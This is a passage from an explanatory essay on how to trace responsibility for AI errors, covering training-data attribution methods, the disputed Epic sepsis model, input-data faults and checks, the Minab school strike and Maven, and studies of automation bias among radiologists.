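Scoring each record by the effect of removing it works poorly for the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data. The model learned from hundreds of records that asthmatics survive, so removing any one of them would change almost nothing. Each record gets a small score even though together they produced the wrong output. Data valuation by Shapley values, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2019, handles this better. Records are added to an empty training set one at a time, and the model is retrained after each. A record's value is the average change it makes when added, over all possible orders. Two identical records can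 both score zero when an investigator removes them singly, because the other is still in the data. Under Shapley values they share the credit or blame, since each is added before the other in half of the orders. This method requires even more retraining, so in practice people sample a limited number of orders.

Neither method helps much with a group missing from the training data, because it has no records to score. In the spending study, every label had the same defect, and removing any one patient would not have fixed it. Scores for individual examples are therefore most useful for finding wrong labels and outdated records.

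### How far to trust these methods on large models

The influence formula assumes that training has brought the loss to a true minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. A small statistical model can come close to this, and its developer could also retrain it instead of using the formula. Large neural networks usually violate both conditions. Their Hessian is also too large to compute in full, since a model with 7 billion parameters would need a table with about 49 billion billion entries. Researchers use approximations instead, and Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the usual fixes to the formula also change what it estimates. Even exact retraining gives unstable answers, because two runs on the same data can differ by chance.

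Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Researchers cited by Sindlinger and colleagues asked models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters factual questions, then looked for documents that supported the answers. A supporting document appeared among the 500 highest-scoring documents in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

That result leaves open whether the method failed or the model had learned the fact elsewhere. Sindlinger and colleagues tried to distinguish these two cases. They trained one model on a body of text and another on the same text without any sentences that had a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("the boy hurt himself") or a particular fact. If only the model trained on the full text got the test sentences right, it must have learned the property from the removed sentences, and a good attribution method should find them. On average, the examples that scored as influential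 were relevant, but many did not contain the property itself. How often this happened depended on the property, the model size and the approximation. Their largest model was trained on 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words), far fewer than a commercial language model.

A further experiment gives one reason for the misses. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents each answer came from. TRAK, a widely used method, found about 90 per cent of the right documents when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10 per cent when each had fifty. Its success fell almost to zero when they added irrelevant documents phrased like the questions. A simple search formula from the 1990s that only matches words did well throughout, although the invented names made its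 task easy.

The choice of loss caused part of the problem. Under the standard loss, the gradient for a word is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that word. Once the model has learned a fact and $p$ reaches 0.99, the word that states the fact keeps only a hundredth of its weight, and the surrounding words outweigh it. Yu and colleagues switched to a loss without this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. The share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. The new loss also helped on an existing benchmark with real facts, where the researchers checked the results by retraining.

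These methods can therefore help identify training data that may have caused an error. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing the sentences scored as most influential damaged a model's grammar more than removing the same number at random. But the scores are too unreliable to settle who was at fault without a retraining test. The methods also disagree with each other, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the one that supports the claim they want to make. A developer accused of using a faulty dataset would have an obvious motive to do this.

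### Which stage of training was it?

When dividing responsibility for a fault, it may be more useful to find the training stage that caused it than the individual record. Developers usually train a model on broad data first and then adjust it on narrower data, and a different organisation often does the adjusting. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) ask how the finished model would have behaved if the updates from one stage had never happened.

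Their method treats each update as a small change to the parameters, estimates how later training would have amplified or damped that change, and adds up the effects of all the changes in a stage. Unlike most methods for scoring examples, it accounts for training settings, such as the size of each update. These settings matter because the same bad data does more damage when a developer trains on it with larger updates.

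To check the estimates, the researchers retrained models with a stage left out. On chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, the estimates' correlation with the retraining results was 0.93, 0.98 and 0.74 for the three stages. On photographs of faces, it ranged from 0.55 to 0.84. The method also identified stages in which a model for detecting abusive comments had come to rely on mentions of race, gender or religion. Retraining without the three worst stages reduced this reliance.

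The possible error grows quickly with the amount of training that follows a stage, so the method should be most reliable for late stages. The results only partly support this, because the last X-ray stage had the weakest match. If it holds in general, investigators will find it easier to show what the last organisation in the chain did than what the first one did. That would put a hospital that adjusts another organisation's model at a disadvantage. The method also needs a detailed log of the training run. Zhang and colleagues tested it on small and medium-sized models and regard its use on the largest ones as an open question.

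### The Epic sepsis model, a disputed diagnosis

None of these tools has settled the best-known argument about a medical model's errors, which concerns Epic Systems' sepsis model. Epic supplies electronic records to more than half of American hospitals, and the model in its software scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. The first version is a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted readings and converts the total into a risk. Epic built it with data from three health-care organisations that it has not named.

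In 2021 University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on patients at their own hospital. It covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays over ten months in 2018 and 2019, according to a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7 per cent. The model missed 67 per cent of these cases, although it sent alerts for 18 per cent of all stays. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that only 12 per cent of patients who triggered an alert went on to have sepsis.

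The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

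In *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, Santoro (2026) blames the hospital's records. According to Santoro, staff entered laboratory values and vital signs late, or in fields the model could not read, and the same records would have misled a clinician just as much. That would make the misses an input fault, and the hospital would be responsible for them. Santoro uses the case to illustrate a wider distinction between bad data and flawed systems.

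Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, explained the result differently, giving two reasons related to how Epic built the model. Epic had taken its labels from billing codes, which departments and hospitals use differently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict what Singh called "sepsis that was recognized by clinicians", at the time they recognised it. This is the same kind of fault as in the spending study, because Epic used recognition by a doctor as a proxy for the disease, and doctors miss cases.

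Later work at the same hospital supports Singh. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospital stays and varied which of the model's scores they counted. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 when they counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered a relevant test or treatment. All three figures come from the same model and the same hospital's records, and the model could hardly have reached 0.87 if those records had been as unreadable as Santoro suggests. It did well once the records contained signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some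 of the model's inputs probably encode that suspicion.

The same study gives some support to Santoro's reading. The model had less data early in a stay, with a median of 22 orders for tests and medicines, against 79 by the time patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues accept that this explains part of the drop. But the records were thin because doctors had not yet ordered the tests, which is different from staff filing results late or in the wrong place. The researchers also built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 over the same two stages, a smaller drop than Epic's model had.

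#### Mismatch between training and deployment

Errors can also come from a mismatch between training and deployment, in which the patients, measurements or definitions where a model is used differ from those it learned from. This can happen even when both sets of records are accurate, just as a scale that reports pounds and software that uses kilograms may each work correctly but produce errors when combined.

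Several studies point to such a mismatch. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals covering more than 800,000 patient visits. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to detect in people who are already very sick. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the model in two public emergency departments in Houston, where most patients were Hispanic or Black and many were poor. The model caught 14.7 per cent of cases within the six hours after an alert, and half of its correct alerts came after sepsis had begun. The researchers think these patients probably differed considerably from those in Epic's data, but they could not check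 this directly. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found an average AUC of 0.65 across three studies with 922,754 patients or visits. Michigan's result was therefore typical, and poor record-keeping at one hospital cannot explain it.

The definition of sepsis had changed as well. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that the definition it now uses did not exist when it developed the first model. Changing the definition can alter a model's apparent accuracy even if its scores stay the same. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 visits. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC of Epic's second model ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. That spread is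 smaller than the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's, and it comes from a different model, so definitions probably explain only part of the gap. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently.

The most direct comparison is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which ran Epic's first and second models side by side on live records at four health systems, including Michigan. The first model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the second's from 0.82 to 0.92, and the second did better at every site. Because both models read the same records, this is strong evidence that the first model was at fault. The records may also have contributed, since each site had adjusted the second model on its own past patients, which may have fitted it to local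 record-keeping habits. Missing inputs still caused trouble. At Michigan, the researchers had to exclude 30 per cent of sepsis patients, because they met the criteria within the first hour but had no blood count by then, and Epic does not consider the model's scores reliable without one.

Santoro may know of problems with Michigan's records that the researchers did not report, but the article cites no audit of those records. The published evidence points more to a badly chosen label combined with a mismatch between Epic's data and the hospitals that used the model. Gaps in the early records made the problem worse.

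### Who could have prevented the fault

Whoever supplies records can say when they date from, what the codes mean and which patients are missing. A hospital that supplies its billing data knows that coders work to get bills paid, so it can warn a developer that the codes are a poor guide to who was ill. It cannot be expected to foresee every use of the data. Labellers can prevent wrong labels by having a second person check a sample, if their employer pays for the time.

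The developer chooses what to predict. No supplier of insurance records could have stopped the developer from using spending as a measure of need, and no labeller was involved. The developer is also best placed to notice a missing group, by comparing the people in the data with those the product is meant for, and to replace old records before each release.

Mismatch is different because the developer may never see the hospital where the model is used, but the buyer can test for it. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, ran Epic's second model for more than five months without showing its scores to clinicians, and Dutta and colleagues used the results to evaluate it before anyone relied on it. Such a test also shows where to set the alert threshold. In the study by Wong and colleagues, Emory Healthcare in Georgia caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases with a cut-off of 37, whereas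 Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 to catch the same share. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Yet Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them locally.

A buyer who skips the test bears some of the responsibility, but testing a model is easier than repairing it. Michigan could measure the first model's AUC but could not inspect or correct the labels, so it could only move the cut-off, add checks by staff or switch the model off. More than 100 organisations were still using the model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study appeared. If it misses a patient at one of them, Epic is still responsible for the label, but the hospital has had ample warning.

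Epic sets the design and the list of inputs for its second model, but the hospital now trains it on its own patients. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 visits from early 2023. This reduces the mismatch, but it also makes the hospital responsible for supplying training data. If its staff record sepsis badly, the model will learn to repeat their errors, and the hospital can no longer say that the fault was already in the software when it arrived.

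## Faults that come from input data

An input fault, such as a mistyped oxygen reading, usually spoils a single decision, but a wrong entry in a shared database can spoil every decision that uses it until somebody corrects it.

Most input faults are hard to notice because the model receives something that looks ordinary.

| Input fault | Example from a hospital | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
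| Stale | The kidney test is three weeks old, and the patient's kidneys failed yesterday | A normal result |
| Mistyped | A nurse types a temperature of 36.9 for 39.6 | A patient without a fever |
| Missing | Nobody ran a blood test, so the software fills in the average | A typical result that no laboratory produced |
| Wrong record | A nurse scans the wristband of the patient in the next bed | A real patient, but the wrong one |
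| Degraded by a sensor | Cold fingers weaken the signal to an oxygen clip | A reading that is too low |
| Outside the model's conditions | Staff use a model built for adults on a two-year-old | Correct readings that mean something else in a small child |

Missing values are dangerous because software often hides them. Many models cannot run with a blank, so the software fills it with an average or the last known value. A patient who arrives close to collapse may have no test results yet, and average values will make her look healthier than she is. The doctor who sees her score may not be able to tell that the software filled in half the values behind it.

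A heart rate of 120 is normal for the two-year-old but fast for an adult, so the model scores a healthy child as ill even though her data were entered correctly. The fault lies in the decision to use the model on her, and perhaps in a product that did not prompt for her age.

Language models add two further kinds of input fault, one of which is the incomplete prompt. Suppose a doctor asks which painkiller would suit a patient with a bad back, but doesn't mention that the patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The model suggests ibuprofen, which raises the patient's risk of bleeding. A form with a required field for current medicines would have exposed the omission, but a free-text prompt doesn't. The developer can instruct the model to ask about medicines before it answers, but nobody can list every fact that might matter.

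The other input fault is retrieving the wrong document. Many products search a library before the language model answers and add the best matches to the prompt. The search typically converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Because closeness reflects similar meaning, the search can pick a withdrawn guideline on blood thinners instead of the very similar one that replaced it. The model may then summarise the withdrawn guideline accurately and recommend a dose that doctors abandoned years ago. This fault is external for the team that trained the language model, but internal for the company that sells the model together with the search tool, because the company's own component chose the document.

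### What the usual checks miss

The simplest defence is a range check, which compares each value with preset limits. It rejects an oxygen level of 980 per cent but accepts 98 typed instead of 88. Tighter limits catch more typing errors, but they also reject correct extreme readings, which often come from the patients most in need of help. Range checks are even less useful for categories, since a smoking field will accept "non-smoker" for someone who smokes.

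A timestamp records when something happened to a piece of data, and provenance records where the data came from and who changed it. Software can use timestamps to reject a kidney result from three weeks ago while accepting a height from last year. But a record may have separate dates for when somebody observed the fact, when a clerk entered it and when someone last edited it. If a clerk corrects a spelling in a ten-year-old record today, software that uses the date of the latest edit will treat the old observation as new. Even a recent result with a correct date may belong to a different patient.

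Detection of unfamiliar inputs compares the whole case with the training data. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the way measurements vary together. For two measurements, such as height and weight, the formula is

$$d^2 = \frac{u^2 - 2\rho uv + v^2}{1 - \rho^2}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the patient's height and weight, each in standard deviations above or below the average, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. If $\rho$ is 0.6, a patient whose weight is two standard deviations above average and whose height is one above gets a distance of 2.0. A second patient with the same weight but a height one standard deviation below average gets 3.4, although neither measurement is further from average. A developer who sets the limit at 3 would therefore flag only the second patient.

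This catches odd combinations of values that pass range checks, and it can catch a child's data entered into a model for adults. It misses any false input that resembles the training data, such as the normal kidney result from three weeks ago. It also flags correct data about people of unusual build.

As a last defence, a developer can have the model withhold its answer when the estimated probability falls in an uncertain zone, say between 40 and 60 per cent. But an input fault can move a case out of that zone. For example, the mistyped oxygen level might lead the model to put a patient's risk at 10 per cent and answer, when the correct level would have given 50 per cent and no answer. Similarly, a language model instructed to decline when its documents contain no answer will still answer from the withdrawn guideline, because that guideline contains one. Even when the model does decline,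 the person who takes over the case may be reading the same faulty record.

When faults are rare, most of a check's alarms can also be false, so staff soon learn to dismiss them. Suppose one entry in a thousand is wrong, and a check flags 90 per cent of wrong entries and 1 per cent of correct ones. Among 100,000 entries, it flags 90 of the 100 wrong ones and 999 of the correct ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is genuine.

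All these checks use only the recorded data. Catching a false but plausible value requires a second observation of the patient, such as weighing them again, which takes time.

A system that accepts a ten-year-old record without warning anyone has a vulnerability, and its designers are responsible for that even if somebody else let the record go out of date. Under EU law, the deployer, which is the organisation that uses a high-risk AI system under its own authority, also has duties over the input data it controls. When the system does give a warning and people override it, responsibility shifts toward them. Reports about a missile strike in Iran describe both a decade-old record and warnings that commanders set aside.

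### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, all identified by name. They include 123 children, none older than 13. Early official Iranian reports gave 168 dead, and in April the local prosecutor revised the total to 156. A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 deaths and concluded that an American airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

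The building once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images that The New York Times examined show that a fence separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and someone painted the walls blue and pink and marked out a sports field on the asphalt.

The US government has said much less. As of June it had not admitted causing civilian harm, according to Airwars, though it had said that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame or released its findings. Almost everything known about why the missiles hit a school therefore comes from people who spoke anonymously about an unpublished inquiry.

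#### March: an outdated record

Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues published the first explanation in The New York Times on 11 March, in *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. They reported a military investigation's preliminary finding that officers at US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had created the target coordinates from outdated data. The Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied the data, which included a code that still marked the school as a military target.

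The stale data is an input fault, but people briefed on the inquiry already saw that it did not fully explain the strike. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old target data against images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so, or whether the Defense Intelligence Agency held newer information. They had also considered whether AI was to blame, but officials thought this unlikely and attributed the strike to human error.

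Barnes and colleagues cite a precedent that supports the officials, a targeting error that people made without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used old maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three people.

A week later, Albergotti (2026) made a more definite case against blaming AI in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, drawing on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the base had probably been on a target list the military had compiled over decades. Analysts had either missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or failed to add this information to the database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make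 this error because it can take in far more information than people can, and that even an internet search could have revealed the school.

That argument concerns a comparison of old and new images that software could have made if reviewers who noticed something odd had requested it. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had. The report also left open what the military's main targeting software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, did with the old label. Maven combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, helps staff plan strikes, and can suggest targets. It also uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to summarise documents. Albergotti described the military's AI as mostly a tool for finding unknown or moving targets. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior officials described a larger role for it in the war as a whole, saying the Pentagon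 had relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

#### A correct note in the wrong place

A Los Angeles Times investigation later found that an analyst had already noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

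The official database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, although in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. Target vetting, the military's procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, is optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether that review included vetting.

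If this account is right, anyone who consulted the target database got outdated input, but the Defense Department already had the correct information. An investigator who drew the system boundary around Maven would therefore call the fault external, while one who drew it around the whole department would call it internal and ask who should have connected the two tools.

#### July: warnings that commanders bypassed

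In July, CNN's sources shifted attention from the database to the people who used it. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets contained alerts about outdated intelligence. Senior commanders had repeatedly received warnings to verify it again. Analysts could not update everything before the strikes began, and the commanders went ahead. In the version of CNN's reporting published by the American broadcaster KEYT, two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

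On this account, a timestamp check did produce a warning. The vulnerability was that commanders could approve a target without resolving it. Designers could have required a fresh image before approval, although a commander in a hurry might have found a way around that too.

The inquiry had slowed by then. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a second CNN report, in which sources said that nobody had ordered the fuller intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One source said the review could not run alongside the independent investigation. An official said that investigators had submitted findings to Central Command in April, but that the causes needed more examination because the layers of mistakes went back years. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports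 that members of Congress publicly demanded the findings on 13 July.

#### September and October: too much confidence in Maven

On 25 September the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi covered a report that attributed the strike to outdated intelligence and to faults in a fast, AI-assisted targeting system. EconoTimes gives more detail on what Bloomberg learned from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted these recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes.

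Bloomberg also reported a cause unrelated to software. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked this omission to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. It described Maven as informing a human decision and did not report that the software had ordered or carried out the attack.

As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its findings or announced a release date. Jason Crow, a member of Congress, had asked for one by 26 October. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) also covered this plan. David Petraeus, a retired general, said on 23 October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was not a finding of the inquiry.

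### How the named cause changed

The outdated record appears in all these accounts. Later reports still listed it as a cause and added reasons why nobody had caught it: a note in an unconnected tool, warnings that commanders bypassed, staff who relied too much on Maven, and specialists who never saw the site. In March, "human error" mostly meant mistakes by the people who maintained and checked the data. By October, it also covered the actions of commanders in a hurry and of whoever had decided to reduce the civilian-harm team.

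These additions are less well established than the outdated record, because they come from unnamed people whose organisations may have reasons to blame each other. An intelligence official might prefer to blame commanders who ignored warnings, and a commander might prefer to blame software. The accounts also do not establish whether the people who read Maven's recommendation could see the warning about the record's age. If they could, they ignored it, but if Maven displayed the recommendation without the warning, its design helped to cause the strike.

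*When Intelligence Fails*, a Just Security legal analysis written when only the preliminary finding was known, argues that command responsibility for a war crime would be hard to establish without evidence that commanders had received a specific warning about the school's classification. Dereliction of duty under American military law requires less. A prosecutor must show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and culpably failed to perform it. CNN's sources described warnings about outdated intelligence in general, which would support a charge of dereliction more readily than one of command responsibility. The UN mission, however, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

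### Santoro's two lines of accountability

Santoro wrote about Minab in June, before the reports by CNN and Bloomberg described here. He argues that public debate confuses two kinds of failure. In the first, the information is wrong, and anyone relying on it will probably make a bad decision. In the second, the information is right but the system draws a bad conclusion from it. Minab is his main example of the first kind, because a person consulting the same database would have reached the same conclusion. For the second, he uses a scenario raised by military researchers, in which fighters unlawfully use one civilian vehicle and a targeting system then classifies all similar vehicles as legitimate targets. The observation about the first vehicle is accurate, but no human analyst would generalise from it in that way.

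The distinction matters to Santoro because different people are responsible for each failure. Analysts and database managers are responsible for an outdated label, while designers, testers and the officials who authorised the system are responsible for a reckless generalisation. The remedies also differ, since more testing of Maven would not have updated the record in Minab, and a perfect database would not stop a model from treating every white van as a military vehicle. Santoro therefore wants separate lines of accountability for data and for systems, and wants an investigation that finds a fault in one to examine the other before it closes. He also warns against treating spending on data as a substitute for spending on systems, or the reverse, since an agency could modernise its data and leave a defective system in place.

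The distinction is useful and his rule for investigations is good, but he is too confident about where Minab belongs. He had placed the Epic sepsis model in the same category, though the published evidence pointed mainly to how Epic had built it.

### The objection that systems shape what people question

Natali Gbele, a researcher in international law, disputes the separation in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026). International law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Verification usually involves a chain of collecting, analysing and classifying intelligence, and AI may filter or rank the material at several points before an officer sees it. This influences which sites look settled and which look doubtful. Gbele concludes that "human error" may be a misleading name for a mistake at the end of such a chain,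 and that commanders must verify the reliability of the AI system as well as the target.

Just Security describes how this might have happened in Minab. If Maven took in the old label without a verification step, the software may have "laundered" an error it did not create by making an old classification look like the product of fresh analysis.

Santoro's comparison does not resolve this objection. It replaces the machine with a person and keeps the record fixed. This supports the view that the conclusion followed from the record, but it does not show whether people working without Maven would have relied on that record alone. An analyst who spends hours on a list has more opportunity to look at a recent image than one who receives a finished list in minutes. Gbele notes that journalists identified the school from public sources, so the check was feasible.

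The site's history partly supports Santoro, however. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years and never corrected its entry, and the planners of the Belgrade strike trusted an unverified target without any AI. A slower process might also have failed. The hurry may also have come from the commanders, who wanted many targets on the first day and might have skipped checks whatever software they used. But Maven made it practical to prepare so many targets so quickly, so the haste and the software are hard to separate as causes.

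A corrected record would probably have prevented the strike, since military experts told Albergotti that a site identified as a school would have come off the list. Comparing the record with a recent image would probably have prevented it too. The outdated record can therefore be a necessary part of the explanation without being all of it.

The analyst's note from 2019 is the hardest item to place in Santoro's scheme. The note was accurate but the target database was out of date, and the missing link between them was a defect in the design of the department's systems. Investigators looking at the data might blame the staff who never updated the entry, while those looking at the system might blame whoever left the tools unconnected for years. Examining both, as Santoro's rule requires, would reveal this, but only if someone has authority over the connection as well as over each tool.

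The objection therefore weakens Santoro's classification of Minab more than his two lines of accountability. Maven's contribution is still unknown and cannot be determined from a single strike. The Pentagon could learn more by counting how many sites on Maven's first-day list had equally old records, and how many of those its staff checked and removed. Santoro calls the general lack of such figures the "denominator problem", meaning that people count the harms that involve AI without knowing how many decisions could have produced one.

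## Errors by the person operating the system

According to press accounts of Minab, some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, while commanders went ahead despite warnings that the intelligence was old. Classifying both simply as "human error" hides that they need different remedies. Helping staff notice the danger they missed would not have prevented the commanders' error, because the commanders already knew of a danger.

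### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The psychologist James Reason drew the usual distinctions in his 1990 book *Human Error*. In a slip, the person means to do the right thing but does something else because their attention fails. In a lapse, they forget a step. In a mistake, they do what they planned, but the plan is wrong. In a violation, they knowingly break a rule, usually without wanting to harm anyone.

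| Type | Example with an AI system | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A radiologist means to reject a finding that the software has marked, but clicks "accept", the next button | More space between the buttons and a way to undo the click |
| Lapse | A nurse pauses a sepsis alert while moving a patient and forgets to switch it back on | An alert that restarts by itself |
| Mistake | A programmer lets an AI agent delete a database that he believes is a test copy, but it is the live one | A screen that shows which database the agent is using |
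| Violation | A lawyer skips her firm's required check of a chatbot's citations because the deadline is in an hour | More time, or a filing system that asks for proof of the check |

Telling people to be careful does little to prevent slips and lapses, because they are unintentional. After a violation, investigators should examine the rule as well as the person who broke it. If a lawyer skips a required check and half the firm does the same, they probably all face the same deadlines.

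The categories depend on what the person intended, which logs rarely record. A log entry that reads "accepted" looks the same whether the radiologist's hand slipped, she misjudged the image, or she accepts all of the system's outputs late in the day. Investigators have to ask her, and she may have reasons to prefer one explanation.

### From "user error" to "use error"

Calling a mistake "user error" blames the user before anyone has investigated. A medical device manufacturer could use the term to blame a nurse and leave the device unchanged. William Hyman objected to it in a 1995 editorial for a medical-device magazine, "The Issue Is 'Use,' Not 'User,' Error". International standards for medical devices later adopted "use error", which they define to include device responses the user did not expect. According to IEC 62366, the standard on making devices usable, such errors commonly come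 from poor interface design, and many involve no carelessness.

Changing the term doesn't guarantee a better investigation, and some official definitions still treat the two terms as nearly the same. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel made the deeper objection that people usually call an action an error only after it turns out badly. A doctor who accepts a model's wrong score without checking it does the same when the score is right. An investigator should therefore find out how the doctor and her colleagues normally work, as well as what she did on the day the patient died.

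The standard excludes "abnormal use" from the manufacturer's responsibility. To qualify, the person must deliberately act against the device's normal use, and the manufacturer must have no further reasonable way to control the risk through the user interface. Sabotage would usually meet both conditions. A nurse who silences an alarm that sounds every four minutes acts deliberately, but if the manufacturer could reasonably have reduced the false alarms, her act is not abnormal use and the manufacturer can remain partly responsible.

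### Why a usually correct system is hard to supervise

Automation bias can lead an operator to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. This happens less from laziness than because checking takes time and rarely finds an error. Suppose a model is right in 98 cases out of 100 and a proper check takes four minutes. A doctor with fifty cases in a shift would spend three hours and twenty minutes on checks to find, on average, one error. She would find none on more than a third of her shifts, and on those shifts a colleague who skipped every check would have done equally well. If the model improves, each check becomes even less likely to find an error.

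People are also poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 essay *Ironies of Automation* that operators who seldom do a task themselves lose practice at it, yet designers rely on them to take over the cases that the machine cannot handle.

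Language models may make this worse because their fluent, assured wording can make an answer sound more certain than is justified. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### Radiologists given wrong advice

According to the review, the clearest estimate of the effect comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The lowest categories mean the image shows nothing worrying, and the highest mean it probably shows cancer. For each mammogram, the radiologists also saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product and knew which suggestions were wrong. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system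 seem credible, and twelve of the next forty were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the software's suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested its staff only on such cases would not learn how much they differed when the software was wrong. More experienced radiologists did better on the misleading cases, but even the very experienced ones got more than half of them wrong.

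The percentages may not apply in a real clinic. A tool that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases would give radiologists many chances to become suspicious, so a more accurate one might mislead them more often when it failed. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how many of the twelve the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* makes that comparison for brain scans. Nine readers looked at 20 scans with and without AI annotations, some of which marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). On the scans with false findings, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the annotations and in only 7 of 30 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very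 experienced readers. Each group's 30 readings came from only a few people, so the study is weak evidence that experts are immune to this bias, especially given the mammography result.

A changed opinion is not always a sign of automation bias. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their ratings after seeing the software's output. Some said it had pointed out something they had overlooked, which is a proper use of the tool. About as many said they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When residents' confidence changed but their rating did not, the main reason was trust in the software.

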